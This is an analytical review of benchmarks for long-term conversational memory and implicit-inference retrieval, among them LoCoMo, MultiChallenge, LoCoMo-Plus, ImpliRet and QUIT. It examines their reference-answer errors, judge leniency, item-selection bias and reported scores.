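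penfieldlabs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, checked the reference answers to the 1,540 commonly used questions and found 99 errors that affect scores, or 6.4%. That is nearly twice the 3.3% average that penfieldlabs cites for ten major machine-learning benchmarks.

One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but in the chat a speaker only says "this beauty" about a photo, and the caption mentions a red sports car. The car's model name appears only in the search terms used to find the photo, which memory systems do not receive. Another reference answer wrongly gives Sunday's date for "last Saturday" in a chat that took place on a Thursday, so a system that counts the days correctly is marked incorrect. In 24 cases, the reference answer attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

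The audit is self-published, but Yu and colleagues also found wrong reference answers and excluded the affected questions when they traced LazyMem's errors.

penfieldlabs concludes that a perfect system could score no more than about 93.6%. In practice the limit is less strict, since a judge may accept a right answer that conflicts with a wrong reference. Still, when two systems both score around 90%, a difference of a point or two may depend on which of them happens to repeat the errors. The errors have also spread to *Locomo-Plus* (2026), which adds a new type of question but, according to penfieldlabs, keeps all 1,540 old ones unchanged.

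### How lenient the judge is

Many studies use GPT-4o-mini as the judge. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) reports the judge's scores alongside F1, as the average and spread of three judge runs. Repeated runs show how consistent the judge is, but not whether it consistently marks too many answers correct.

To test for that, penfieldlabs generated a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions, always on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini, with the same prompts and settings as in published studies, accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two thirds of vague answers that left out all the details. A memory system that finds the right conversation but misses the detail would tend to give this kind of vague answer.

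A judge can do this badly on wrong answers and still agree with human markers on most answers. The 62.81% is a share of wrong answers only, all of them written to stay on topic. A comparison with human markers would use the answers that systems actually give, and many of those would be right and easy to accept.

Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers, of which 681 are right, in line with the average accuracy in the *EvalMem* experiments, and accepts every right one. If all 319 wrong answers contain a specific error and the judge misses 11% of them, it makes about 35 mistakes and agrees with people 96.5% of the time. If all 319 are as vague as those from penfieldlabs, it makes about 200 mistakes and agrees with people 80% of the time. A high agreement rate therefore suggests that the sample contained few vague wrong answers or that the judge was better at spotting them. The judge might still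 be less reliable with a system that gives vague answers more often.

The same reasoning gives a rough range for published scores. If a judge accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and all of the right ones, a system with true accuracy *t* will appear to score

$$s = t + a(1 - t)$$

An apparent score of 90.6% would mean a true accuracy of about 89% if the judge accepts 11% of wrong answers, and about 75% if it accepts 62.8%. On the open-domain questions, where the apparent score is 77%, the same error rates would give about 74% and 38%. The lower figures assume that every wrong answer is vague, which is unlikely. However, the judge may accept wrong open-domain answers more often than wrong dates, because there is often no single name or number to check.

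Judges can also be too strict. The DeepSeek judge rejected about 100 of the smaller LazyMem's 314 answers, but Yu and colleagues' annotators confirmed only 60 of those as errors. In the other 40 or so, either the reference answer or the judge was wrong. Counting only the confirmed errors would raise LazyMem's score from 68% to about 81%, before subtracting any wrong answers the judge had accepted.

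## Requests that depend on an earlier remark without mentioning it (MultiChallenge and LoCoMo-Plus)

A LoCoMo question identifies what the system should look for. For example, a question about when Caroline went to the support group names both the person and the event. People who use an assistant more often ask for something new and expect it to take into account what they have already said. In *MultiChallenge*, Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that produces training data and benchmarks.

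### The nut allergy

In their published example, a user in a hurry wants a restaurant in downtown Chicago for dinner with a girlfriend. Both love Italian food, and the user adds, "Btw she has nut allergies." The assistant suggests some places. The user thanks it, then asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home, with all the ingredients listed.

The last request doesn't mention the allergy or ask what the girlfriend can eat. The model has to apply a remark about restaurants to baking and identify which ingredients contain nuts. Marzipan and praline are easier to miss than walnuts because their names don't include the word "nut". The question about Anna and the paella at least asked which dish to avoid, but nothing in this request prompts the model to look for a problem.

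Sirdeshmukh and colleagues call these "inference memory" items. They make up 113 of the benchmark's 273 conversations. The other 160 test whether a model keeps following an instruction from the first turn, edits the right version of a text after several revisions, and maintains its earlier statements when the user wrongly contradicts them.

### Writing and marking the items

Language models drafted the conversations. One planned a conversation meant to lead an assistant into a mistake, a second played the user, and a third, picked at random from six leading models, replied. The program saved a conversation only if the planner detected a mistake before the turn limit. Trained annotators then edited the drafts, and separate reviewers checked the result. Editing a draft took 73.6 minutes on average, about half the time needed to write an item from scratch, and changed roughly a quarter of the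 text.

Countless dessert recipes would be acceptable, so there is no reference answer to compare a reply with. Instead, an annotator wrote a yes-or-no question for each item that a judge can answer from the reply alone. For the desserts, the question is whether any of the recipes contains nuts. (Sirdeshmukh and colleagues describe "yes" as the passing answer, but here "yes" means failure, so anyone who reuses the questions has to check which answer counts as a pass.)

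With these questions, LLM judges agreed with human raters 93.95% of the time. When the judges instead received the whole conversation and the general criteria for the category, they agreed only 37.33% of the time. A judge that failed every reply would have agreed with the raters much more often, because the raters failed about 79% of the replies to inference-memory items. The judges without the questions must have accepted more than half of the bad replies to those items, probably because they overlooked remarks like the one about the allergy, just as the tested models did. The yes-or-no question avoids this problem because the annotator has already made the inference.

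### The first scores

Human raters marked the replies of the same six models that had helped to draft the conversations. These are their scores on the inference-memory items:

| Model | Score |
|---|---:|
| o1-preview | 41.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 17.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.3% |
| Mistral Large | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% |

All six date from 2024. GPT-4o's score corresponds to about six items.

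Conversation length does not explain the failures. The conversations average five turns and about 1,230 words, far less than any of these models can process, and scores on the whole benchmark showed no visible trend as the number of turns increased. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in the reasoning the context requires. But no conversation has more than ten turns, so the lack of a trend is little evidence of how models would handle a remark made weeks earlier.

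MultiChallenge reports no human score, and neither does its public leaderboard. Reviewers checked that the models' failures were fair to count, but this doesn't measure how often people would remember the allergy if they were given the same conversation and asked for recipes. Without a human score, nobody can calculate a chance-corrected gap between people and models.

### Keeping the items that models fail

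The scores also depend on how the items were selected. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept an item only if at least three of the six models failed it, so no item can have more than three correct replies, and the six models' average can't exceed 50%.

Suppose that each of six models handles 80% of the candidate items correctly and that their mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that at least three of them fail the same item is

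$$1 - \left(0.8^6 + 6 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^5 + 15 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8^4\right) \approx 0.099$$

The three terms in brackets are the chances that no model, exactly one or exactly two fail. Of 1,000 candidates, about 99 would survive. On around 82 of those, three models would be right. On about 15, two would be right, and on one or two, only one. The average score on the surviving items would be

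$$\frac{82 \times 3 + 15.4 \times 2 + 1.5 \times 1}{98.9 \times 6} \approx 0.47$$

So models that get four out of five requests right would appear to fail more often than they succeed.

The six real models averaged 21% on the inference-memory items, well below 47%. They may have scored much lower than 80% on the unfiltered candidates. But models also often make the same mistakes, which strengthens the effect of the filtering. If all six failed the same fifth of the candidates and passed the rest, each would be right 80% of the time, but all six would score zero on the items that remained. The drafting stage had also discarded conversations that did not lead an assistant into a mistake. We therefore can't infer from the published scores how often GPT-4o would have forgotten an allergy in ordinary use.

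The rule lowers scores less for models outside the six. A seventh model whose mistakes were unrelated to theirs would still score 80% on the surviving items. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, scored 17.7% on inference memory, higher than four of the six. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is "inevitably biased" against the models they used to choose the items. QUIT, a search benchmark, uses filtering for a different purpose, to remove questions that models can already answer without searching.

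### Scores from 2026

Gupta and Siegel announced in *MultiChallenge Update* (March 2026) that they had revised 54 items, about a fifth of the benchmark, to reduce ambiguity and had made Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge. On the revised benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.96% on inference memory, about twice o1-preview's score in the original paper, though the changes mean that the two scores are not strictly comparable. Several other models scored above 70%.

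Inference memory is now one of the easier of MultiChallenge's four categories. Gemini 3 Pro averaged only 65.67% across all four, and no model scored above 57.5% on editing the right version of a text.

Newer models have raised the overall score. Scale Labs, the company's research site, lists GPT 6.1 Sol first with 81.95%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 78.70% and Muse Spark with 75.52%. It doesn't list their inference-memory scores separately, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 16 points higher on inference memory than overall, so the newest models probably score above 82% on requests like the one for desserts.

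Reasoning at length before replying usually helps, but not always. In Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* ranking from earlier in 2026, GPT-5.1 scored 63.4% overall in its "thinking" mode and 51.2% in its "instant" mode. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% without thinking and 37.2% at its maximum setting. The ranking includes no explanation for this drop.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, includes a harder version of the same demand. In the second turn, a user complains that there is cat hair all over the couch. More than forty turns about skincare, television dramas and yoga follow. In turn 45, the user asks for ten pretty, long-blooming flowers for the living room and bedroom, and mentions lilies and roses. The model has to infer from the hair that there is a cat at home, and then leave out lilies, which can kill cats, and every other flower that is toxic to them,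 including tulips and hyacinths.

A reply that breaks the central rule, here by recommending any toxic flower, scores zero. Other replies earn points for details such as warning the user and suggesting safe alternatives. On the 34 tasks of this type, GPT-5.5 scored 71.2 out of 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.0, and Grok 4.5 scored 48.9. Ye and colleagues tested five models both with and without thinking, and thinking raised their scores by between 13 and 21 points.

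Grok made some errors even when it recalled the earlier remark. In a pet-safety task, it took the cat into account and identified lilies as toxic, but recommended other flowers that are also dangerous to cats. Ye and colleagues attribute its low score both to gaps in knowledge and to inconsistent use of the knowledge it had. A test that supplied the list of toxic flowers would help to separate the two causes.

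These scores also depend on how the tasks were selected. Ye and colleagues chose the 34 tasks from 64 candidates, partly by how difficult they were for models and how well they separated strong models from weak ones. They excluded tasks that had become too easy and tasks that every model failed in uninformative ways.

### A cue and a request with no words in common

An allergy and a dessert both relate to food, so a search for remarks similar in meaning to the request might still find the right one. *Locomo-Plus* uses remarks and requests that have no topic in common. In its example, a user says early on that they are preparing for an important exam and want to minimise distractions. Much later, they ask whether to start watching a new television series that everyone is talking about. The linking fact is that a gripping series takes up time and attention that a student needs for studying.

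A language model wrote short dialogues in which a speaker reveals a goal, a state of mind, a value or a reason for acting. People kept the dialogues worth remembering. The model then wrote a later request that depended on each one, and a filter removed pairs in which the dialogue and the request shared too many words or were too similar in meaning. After another human check, the researchers inserted each remark and its request into a LoCoMo conversation, some distance apart. This produced 401 items.

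The model receives the request as an ordinary continuation of the chat. In the usual LoCoMo set-up, by contrast, the prompt announces what kind of task is coming, which could lead a model to search its memory when it otherwise wouldn't. An LLM judge then decides whether the reply is consistent with the earlier remark. Some of the original results were:

| System | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---:|---:|
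| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole conversation | 71.8% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4.1, whole conversation | 62.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o with the memory system A-Mem | 59.6% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o with the memory system Mem0 | 57.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o with five retrieved passages | 45.3% | 15.6% |

Retrieval systems were bound to do poorly because the filter removed similar pairs using the same kinds of similarity score that these systems use to find evidence. It left the pairs they were least likely to connect. Even so, models that received the whole conversation did only slightly better. They usually failed to apply the remark about the exam, although it was in their input.

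Some of the "wrong" replies may be defensible, though. A nut allergy usually lasts for years, but an exam is over within weeks, so someone who asks about a series long afterwards may have finished studying. People also take breaks during exams. A friend who remembered the exam might still reasonably answer "Yes, it's great." The main results include no human score, so we can't tell how many people would bring up the exam.

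Later memory systems score much higher. *T-Mem* (2026) reports 80.26% on LoCoMo and 5.45 points less on LoCoMo-Plus, or about 75%. It attributes the improvement to "associative triggers", which are meant to connect a request with a memory that does not resemble it. In an ablation, one kind of trigger, attached to whole scenes of the conversation, accounted for most of the improvement. *JustMem* (2026) reports 62.59%, compared with 31.67% for the best other system it tested. It separates finding the evidence from deciding how closely to read it. Each study used its own set-up, so the scores don't show which system is better.

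If a system can score about 75%, most of the items must have an answer that a judge accepts, so faulty items can't explain most of the original failures. *T-Mem* concludes that a stronger language model alone won't close the gap, because closed models given the full conversation still dropped about 45 points. But the closed models in the original results date from 2025 or earlier. No one appears to have published a score for a leading model from late 2026 that reads the whole conversation, and the improvement on MultiChallenge suggests that such a model would do considerably better.

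### Working out someone's job

A question can also ask openly for something the user never said. In *M3Exam*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built conversations between an assistant and 15 invented users, each with 14 to 18 sessions that include photos, charts and documents. Of the 5,150 questions, 305 require what they call implicit inference, which means combining at least two clues from the history.

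One user, Alex, keeps instructing his technicians and standardising the equipment in a veterinary clinic. Another, Noah, mentions that he is newly hired and is studying a training manual at a coffee shop. Neither states his exact role, but the reference answers are "Senior clinician" for Alex and "Barista in training" for Noah. Systems that retrieved too little gave answers such as "Doctor", "Manager" and "Coffeeshop staff". Other systems came closer with "Veterinary clinic manager" and "Barista".

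Noah's case is fairly clear, because "Barista" doesn't account for the training manual. Alex's is less so, since a clinic manager might also direct technicians and choose equipment. The language model that wrote the conversations started from a description of Alex as a senior clinician, so the reference answer reflects that description as well as the clues in the conversation. Someone who had only the clues could reasonably disagree with that answer.

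The test gave leading models only the sessions containing the evidence, so they did not have to search for it. An LLM judge scored each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. On implicit inference, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.71, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 each averaged 0.69, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.65, and Qwen3.6-Plus averaged 0.38. Partial marks make these averages hard to read as success rates, since a model that always answered "Barista" for a trainee might score 0.5 or more each time.

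The small model Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) averaged 0.05 when given the right sessions in full. It scored up to 0.65, close to Claude Opus 4.6, when a memory system picked out excerpts for it. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is limited more by poor handling of evidence than by its basic ability. The clues about Alex's job, for example, are easier to combine when they are separated from other exchanges and images.

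### How often real conversations need the past

Every item in MultiChallenge and LoCoMo-Plus depends by design on something earlier in the conversation. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at how often this happens in real life. With the users' consent, they released ten people's conversations with an AI companion app, reworded to protect the users' identities. The conversations contain 27,218 messages and last up to 120 days.

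In a random sample of 1,169 user messages, 40 (3.4%) needed something from outside the current thread. The share falls to 1.3% after excluding messages that referred to something still visible on the user's screen. Three of the ten users had no messages in the data that needed anything from outside the thread, or five with that exclusion.

The ten people sent about 12,600 messages over a combined 430 active days, or roughly 29 a day. At 3.4%, about one message per active day depends on the past, so a small percentage can still matter to someone who writes a lot. The longest relationships account for most of these messages.

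When a message did depend on the past, the nearest earlier message it needed was a median of 450 messages back. The furthest was a median of 2,157 messages back, and in one case 12,542. A whole MultiChallenge conversation has at most ten turns. A context window of 128,000 tokens would have included a needed message in 45% of cases, and a window of a million tokens would have held any of the ten histories in full.

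Averages can hide the effect of this distance. Taking the five most recent messages found a needed one 95.9% of the time overall, because most messages only continue the current thread. When the needed message was far back, this method found it only 2.2% of the time, while a search for matching words found it 24.8% of the time.

The 3.4% covers more than requests like the one for dessert recipes, because it includes messages that plainly refer to an earlier event, which are easier to recognise. It may also miss some requests that depend on an earlier remark without mentioning it, because the first step in labelling was to identify what each message referred to, and a request for recipes doesn't refer to anything earlier. Ten users of one companion app are also a narrow sample. Someone who uses an assistant to plan meals for an allergic partner would make requests that depend on earlier remarks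 much more often.

Behnam and colleagues also conclude that AI systems cannot tell when the past matters, because a detector meant to pick out the messages that depended on it caught only 6 of the 40 and raised 40 false alarms. But the detector received only the message and the three before it. Nobody could tell from a request for desserts and three remarks about restaurants that someone had mentioned a nut allergy months ago. The result shows that the latest messages alone aren't enough for a system to decide whether to search the history, but not that a model with the whole history would fail to notice the connection.

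There is better evidence that models make the opposite mistake, bringing up the past when it isn't needed. Behnam and colleagues gave models ten earlier messages, labelled either "retrieved memories" or "earlier turns from this chat". Models used the messages 10 to 14 percentage points more often when they were labelled "retrieved memories", including when nothing from the past was relevant. MultiChallenge's inference-memory items and LoCoMo-Plus can't detect this mistake, so a model that mentioned the exam in reply to every request would still do well on the television question.

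## Searching for evidence that never states the answer (ImpliRet and QUIT)

A system that looks back through a long history still has to find the right remark. In tests on LoCoMo, search found a smaller share of the evidence for open-domain questions, whose answers depend on outside knowledge, than for any other type. Two other benchmarks, ImpliRet and QUIT, focus on this search step. In both, the passage to be found supports the answer but never states it.

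### How search works and how researchers score it

Keyword search finds passages that contain the question's words. The standard method, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for passage length. Search by meaning uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes the passages' embeddings in advance, then embeds each question when it arrives and returns the passages with the closest embeddings.

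Suppose the question is "Who was in the UK?" and the passage says that Lenna was at Big Ben. Keyword search is little help, because the only word they share is "was". An embedding, the list of numbers that represents the passage, may capture some connection, since Big Ben and the UK often appear in the same texts. But the system calculates the embedding before it receives the question, and those numbers also have to represent everything else in the passage. The embedding of a message from someone who would love to visit the UK might well be closer to that of the question.

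Hit@k is the share of questions for which at least one right passage is among the first k results. Another measure, nDCG@10, also takes account of how high the right passage ranks. If there is only one right passage and it comes in position r, the score for that question is

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{\log_2(1 + r)} \quad \text{for } r \le 10$$

and zero if the passage is not in the first ten. First place earns 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. Researchers average these scores over all questions and usually give them as percentages.

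### How ImpliRet leaves a fact unstated

Earlier tests of this kind often used long, complicated questions, so a system could do better by rewriting or splitting them before it searched. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *ImpliRet*, kept the questions simple and put the difficulty into the documents. Each document implies a date, a price or a fact about the world without stating it. For example, a message dated 13 October 2024 might mention a museum visit "seven days ago", and the question is about 6 October. In another case, someone might say that a Prada bag costs $2,000 and a Gucci bag is 20% cheaper, and the question is which bag costs $1,600.

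A program chose the facts in sets of 30, so that each question had only one answer within its set. The language model Llama 3.3 then turned each fact into either a ten-message chat between two friends or a five-sentence reply in an online forum. The 30 chats in a set share a main speaker, who appears in no other set, and the 30 forum replies in a set all answer the same opening post. Taghavi and colleagues then had a second model extract the fact from each text, and kept only the texts where it succeeded. Each kind of fact has 50 sets in each format, which makes six collections of 1,500 documents, or 9,000 in all. Each document is the right answer to one question.

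The Big Ben item shows how the program builds a question about a world fact. It took landmarks from Wikidata, a public database, and dropped any whose name shared a word with its location or whose embedding was too similar to its country's. Llama 3.3 removed names that were too general or revealed the country, and GPT-4o searched the web to check that each remaining landmark was in just one country. The program then assigned Big Ben to a speaker, Lenna, and Llama 3.3 wrote a text that mentions the visit but not the UK. Almost any adult knows that Big Ben is in the UK, but a search system has to use that fact to choose Lenna's post over 29 others by people who visited landmarks elsewhere.

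As with LoCoMo-Plus, the similarity filter makes the test harder for some systems than for others, because it used embeddings from Contriever, one of the search methods that Taghavi and colleagues tested. Wei, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* that model-written benchmarks such as ImpliRet are broader than hand-made ones but can contain invented details and have had limited checking.

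### Finding the right set but not the right document

The best average nDCG@10 in the first version of the paper was 15.07%, for ReasonIR, a search model with 8 billion parameters trained for questions that take reasoning. The published version gives 14.91% as the best score. That matches the average for another model, Dragon+, in the detailed results, where ReasonIR averages only 13.64%. These are the detailed scores:

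| Search method | Chats | Forum posts | Forum posts, world facts only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BM25 (keywords) | 12.8% | 11.7% | 15.2% |
| ColBERT v2 | 13.3% | 15.2% | 17.0% |
| Contriever | 13.3% | 15.3% | 18.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 13.4% | 15.7% | 18.3% |
| Dragon+ | 13.4% | 16.5% | 20.1% |
| ReasonIR | 6.8% | 20.5% | 27.2% |

A score of 15% is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would give. If a search put all 1,500 documents in random order, it would score about 0.3%. But suppose that it always found the right set of 30, from the speaker's name or the forum topic, and then put those 30 in random order. Its expected score would be

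$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{r=1}^{10}\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r)} \approx \frac{4.54}{30} \approx 15.1\%$$

Most of the scores in the table are close to this. BM25's 15.2% on world facts is almost exactly what one would expect, because keywords can lead to the right forum thread but can't connect "UK" to "Big Ben". So the methods probably found the right set most of the time, but could do little better than guess which document in it was right. ReasonIR is the exception. Its 27.2% means it made some use of where landmarks are, but on chats it scored less than half of 15.1%, so it must often have missed the right set.

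BM25 scored 11.8% on dates and 8.1% on prices, the other two kinds of fact in forum posts. Both scores are below the 15.1% expected from random order within the right set. One reason for the low score on dates may be that the program gave nearly every post the date of the next event in the set. A search for 6 October can therefore return a post written on 6 October about an earlier event. If that post always came first and the others followed in random order, the expected score would be about 12.2%.

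### Giving the documents to a model

Taghavi and colleagues also skipped the search and gave the right document to a language model, either alone or with others from the same set. They scored the answers by the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in them. GPT-4.1 did well only when it had a single document to read:

| Documents given to GPT-4.1 | World facts | Prices | Dates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
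| The right one alone | 93.2% | 92.1% | 84.9% |
| The right one and nine others | 62.2% | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| The whole set | 53.9% | 9.3% | 6.9% |

Llama 3.3 averaged 81.9% with one document, 23.2% with ten and 10.7% with the whole set. The length of the text can't be the main difficulty, because 30 forum posts come to about 5,000 tokens and 30 chats to between 14,000 and 17,000. But each document adds work. If there is only one bag, the model can simply name it, whereas with 30 documents it has to calculate up to 30 prices to find the bag that costs $1,600. Questions that depend on world facts need no calculation, and GPT-4.1 kept more than half of its score on them.

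A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can go through the documents one at a time. OpenAI's o4-mini, which does this, scored 55.54% with 30 documents in the published version, compared with 22.9% for GPT-4.1 in the first version. Taghavi and colleagues treat 55.54% as a sign that such reasoning "remains a challenge". The improvement over GPT-4.1 matters at least as much, since both models came out in the same month in 2025. There appears to be no published ImpliRet score for a leading model from 2026, but one that can reason for longer would very likely do better still. It might not need a search, because the largest of the six collections contains about 830,000 tokens, which would fit into a context window of a million.

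### Turning clues into passages

*Inferential Question Answering* (Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) builds QUIT from trivia questions and clues that describe each answer without naming it. Microsoft Copilot had written most of the clues for an earlier dataset, and people had written the rest. For example, the answer to the question of which Spanish-speaking footballer holds the most titles is Lionel Messi, and the clues say that the player comes from Argentina, played for FC Barcelona, won the World Cup and received several Ballon d'Or awards.

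Mozafari and colleagues first removed questions with a clue that gave the answer away. For each of the others, they kept the five clues that best narrowed down the possible answers. They then made a passage from every selection of one or more clues, in every possible order:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}\binom{5}{k}k! = 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 325$$

QUIT has 7,401 questions and 2,405,325 passages, or 325 per question. Each question's five clues can be combined in only 31 ways if order is ignored, so most of the passages repeat the content of others.

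### Removing questions that models can answer from memory

A language model may already know a footballer's record, in which case a right answer doesn't show how well it used the passage. Mozafari and colleagues therefore gave each question, without any passages, to six small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Questions that any of the six answered correctly could go only into the training set. The development and test questions come from those that all six got wrong. The three models that later answered questions from the passages were among these six.

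This is a direct way to separate reading from memory, but it works only for the six models used. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters has stored far more trivia than any of them and could probably answer many of the test questions without the passages. Anyone who tests such a model on QUIT needs to repeat the step and report the model's score without passages.

The other three small models were used to label how relevant each passage was. Each model received the question and a passage and tried to answer. If at least one answered correctly, the passage counted as fully relevant. If none did, it counted as partly relevant, like a passage whose clues fit both Messi and Diego Maradona. Passages made for other questions counted as irrelevant. GPT compared the models' answers with the reference answer, and four people checked the answers it had accepted for the development and test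 questions.

These labels measure whether a passage was useful to a small model, which isn't quite the same as whether it supports the answer. The same five clues could get different labels in different orders if the models happened to answer correctly from one order and not another. A stronger model might also identify Messi from clues that were too vague for any of the three small models.

### Why search does so badly on QUIT

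For comparison, Mozafari and colleagues searched for the same test questions in Wikipedia, where passages usually state the answer. They used the small models to label those passages too. The table gives the share of questions with a fully relevant passage in first place and among the first 100:

| Search method | QUIT, first | QUIT, first 100 | Wikipedia, first | Wikipedia, first 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
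| BM25 | 0.00% | 0.57% | 45.60% | 88.25% |
| Contriever | 6.49% | 22.54% | 45.37% | 90.80% |
| DPR | 9.89% | 23.74% | 29.17% | 80.32% |
| ColBERT | 12.41% | 20.21% | 60.53% | 92.94% |
| BGE | 12.85% | 30.23% | 53.47% | 94.33% |

Part of the difference comes from the labels. BGE ranked a passage about the right answer first for 23.73% of the questions when partly relevant passages counted too, nearly twice as often as when only fully relevant ones did. The repeated passages also contribute, because if BGE mistakes one set of clues for the right one, up to 325 versions of the same wrong passage can fill the results. Looking at the first 100 may then add few new candidates, whereas the first 100 results on Wikipedia are much more varied.

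The questions themselves are another cause. In one of the worked examples given to the models, the question is which season the plant *Mahonia japonica* flowers in. The passage describes the coldest season of the year, with snow, Christmas, short days and hibernating animals. A reader given this passage can answer "winter" without knowing anything about the plant. But a search system needs the answer to find the passage, because the flowering season is all that connects the plant to it, and the test questions are ones that six language models could not answer.

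The passage also gives no real evidence about the plant. If a search returned a description of summer instead, nothing in the text would show that the season was wrong. In ImpliRet, by contrast, someone who reads Lenna's post can confirm that she was in the UK. Not every QUIT question is like the one about the plant, since Messi's awards do have some bearing on who has won the most titles. But when the clues have no connection to the question, a low search score is little evidence of how well a system can infer. A search might even find a passage about winter that belongs to a different question and get no credit for it.

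Mozafari and colleagues tried two ways to improve the results. After training on QUIT, DPR ranked a relevant or partly relevant passage first for 20.91% of questions, up from 18.58%, and ColBERT did so for 21.11%, up from 20.31%. They also tried rerankers, which are models that read each result together with the question and reorder the results. The best reranker raised BGE's share from 23.73% to 27.60%. A reranker can't help much if the right passage isn't among the results it receives.

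### How well small models used the passages

Three of the small models then answered the questions, and only answers identical to an accepted one counted as correct:

| Passages | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Qwen 3, 8 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Found by BGE | 4.11% | 13.14% | 9.61% |
| Found by BGE and reranked | 4.98% | 15.34% | 12.38% |
| Perfect search, then the best reranker | 21.12% | 51.10% | 34.43% |
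| Most favourable passage | 40.68% | 90.16% | 62.50% |

Replacing BGE with perfect search more than tripled Gemma's score, so search is the biggest obstacle for these systems. Mozafari and colleagues attribute the remaining gap below 90.16% to rerankers, which tended to choose passages with three clues when the most helpful passages had five.

The 90.16% is too generous as a measure of reading, however. To get it, Mozafari and colleagues tried every passage for a question and counted the question as answered if any one of them led to the right answer. That gives a model up to 325 attempts. If each attempt had only a 1% chance of success and all were independent, the share of questions answered would be

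$$1 - 0.99^{325} \approx 96\%$$

The attempts are far from independent because the passages repeat the same clues, but many of a model's successes could still come from a lucky ordering. A fairer test would give each model all five clues once. Gemma would probably score between 51% and 90% on it.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that current question-answering systems are "not yet ready for inference-based reasoning". Their results support this for systems that search once, using the methods they tested, and pass what they find to a small model. The results are much weaker evidence that models can't make the inferences, since Gemma answered half of the questions correctly when it received passages about the right subject. The paper also claims that models built for reasoning have no advantage, but this is based only on a comparison of Qwen and Gemma. Those two models differ in much more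 than how they reason, and both were told to give only the answer.

The reading step would very likely be easier for larger models. GPT-4.1 scored 85% to 93% on single ImpliRet documents, which suggests that a capable model can usually draw a simple inference from a short text, although those documents pose a different task. Better reading could not make up for a bad search, because a model given five passages about the wrong footballer can only answer from memory or decline. A larger model could also help with the search by generating likely answers and looking for passages that describe them. That would work well for Messi, but with the plant it would succeed only if the model already knew that the answer was winter. No QUIT results for larger models appear to have been published, so it is unclear how much of the gap they would close.

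### Working out the implications before the search

Newer methods often add the missing information to a document when the system stores it. For example, adding "in the UK" to a text about Big Ben makes it easy to find. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) tested this approach with eight neural search models. Its method uses embeddings to predict which people, places and things a search is likely to miss, then adds information from the opening paragraphs of their Wikipedia articles to the documents where they occur. On ImpliRet, this raised the score by 6.76 points on average over nDCG@5 and nDCG@10, while adding text written by a language model raised it by only 2.21 points. The benefit may have come mainly from the questions about world facts, since an encyclopedia can supply the country of a landmark but not what a speaker paid for a bag or did seven days ago.

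Search models have also improved. Wizwand's *SOTA Downstream retrieval benchmarks and papers with code* lists an nDCG@5 of 50.2% on ImpliRet for NV-Embed-v2. The score is labelled "Multi", which probably means the forum posts. Ranking the posts in the right thread at random would score less than 10%, so this model can often tell the right post from the others in its thread. It isn't clear whether the documents had extra text added. Either way, the conclusion that every search method fails on ImpliRet no longer holds for forum posts.

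*RL-Index* (Lei, Lipka and colleagues, 2026) trains a small Llama model to write the additions, which summarise each document's key points and explain what needs it could meet. During training, the model earned a reward when its text was closer to a matching question than the original document was. The method was tested on BRIGHT, a set of 1,384 real questions in fields such as biology, programming and mathematics. The additions raised BGE's average nDCG@10 from 13.6% to 15.4% and that of a stronger Qwen search model from 23.3% to 25.7%. But an older method that adds likely questions to each document lowered the Qwen model's score to 18.8%. *IndexRAG* (2026) stores "bridging facts" that join information from several documents. If one document names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, a bridging fact lets a single search find the birthplace. Neither method appears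 to have results on ImpliRet or QUIT.

Preparing documents in this way takes time. According to *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026), BM25 can index 7,950 documents a second, while search models based on large language models index as few as 13, even when they generate no new text. At 13 a second, indexing QUIT's passages would take about two days. A fixed collection needs this work only once, but it is needed again whenever the documents change, as they do in an ongoing conversation.

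ImpliRet suits this approach because its unstated facts are easy to predict. A system could convert every "seven days ago" into a date, calculate every price and add the country of every landmark before anyone asks a question. Preparing a passage about winter for the question about *Mahonia japonica* would be much harder, because the system would have to list every plant that flowers in that season and everything else anyone might ask about it.

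## Leaving out the fact that links text and question (NoLiMa and ECHOQA)

A model can get a question wrong even when its input contains the right passage. Suppose a passage mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. The linking fact is that brandade contains salted cod. A model that fails may never have learned this fact, may have learned it but not recalled it when needed, or may have recalled it but not combined it with the remark about Stuart.

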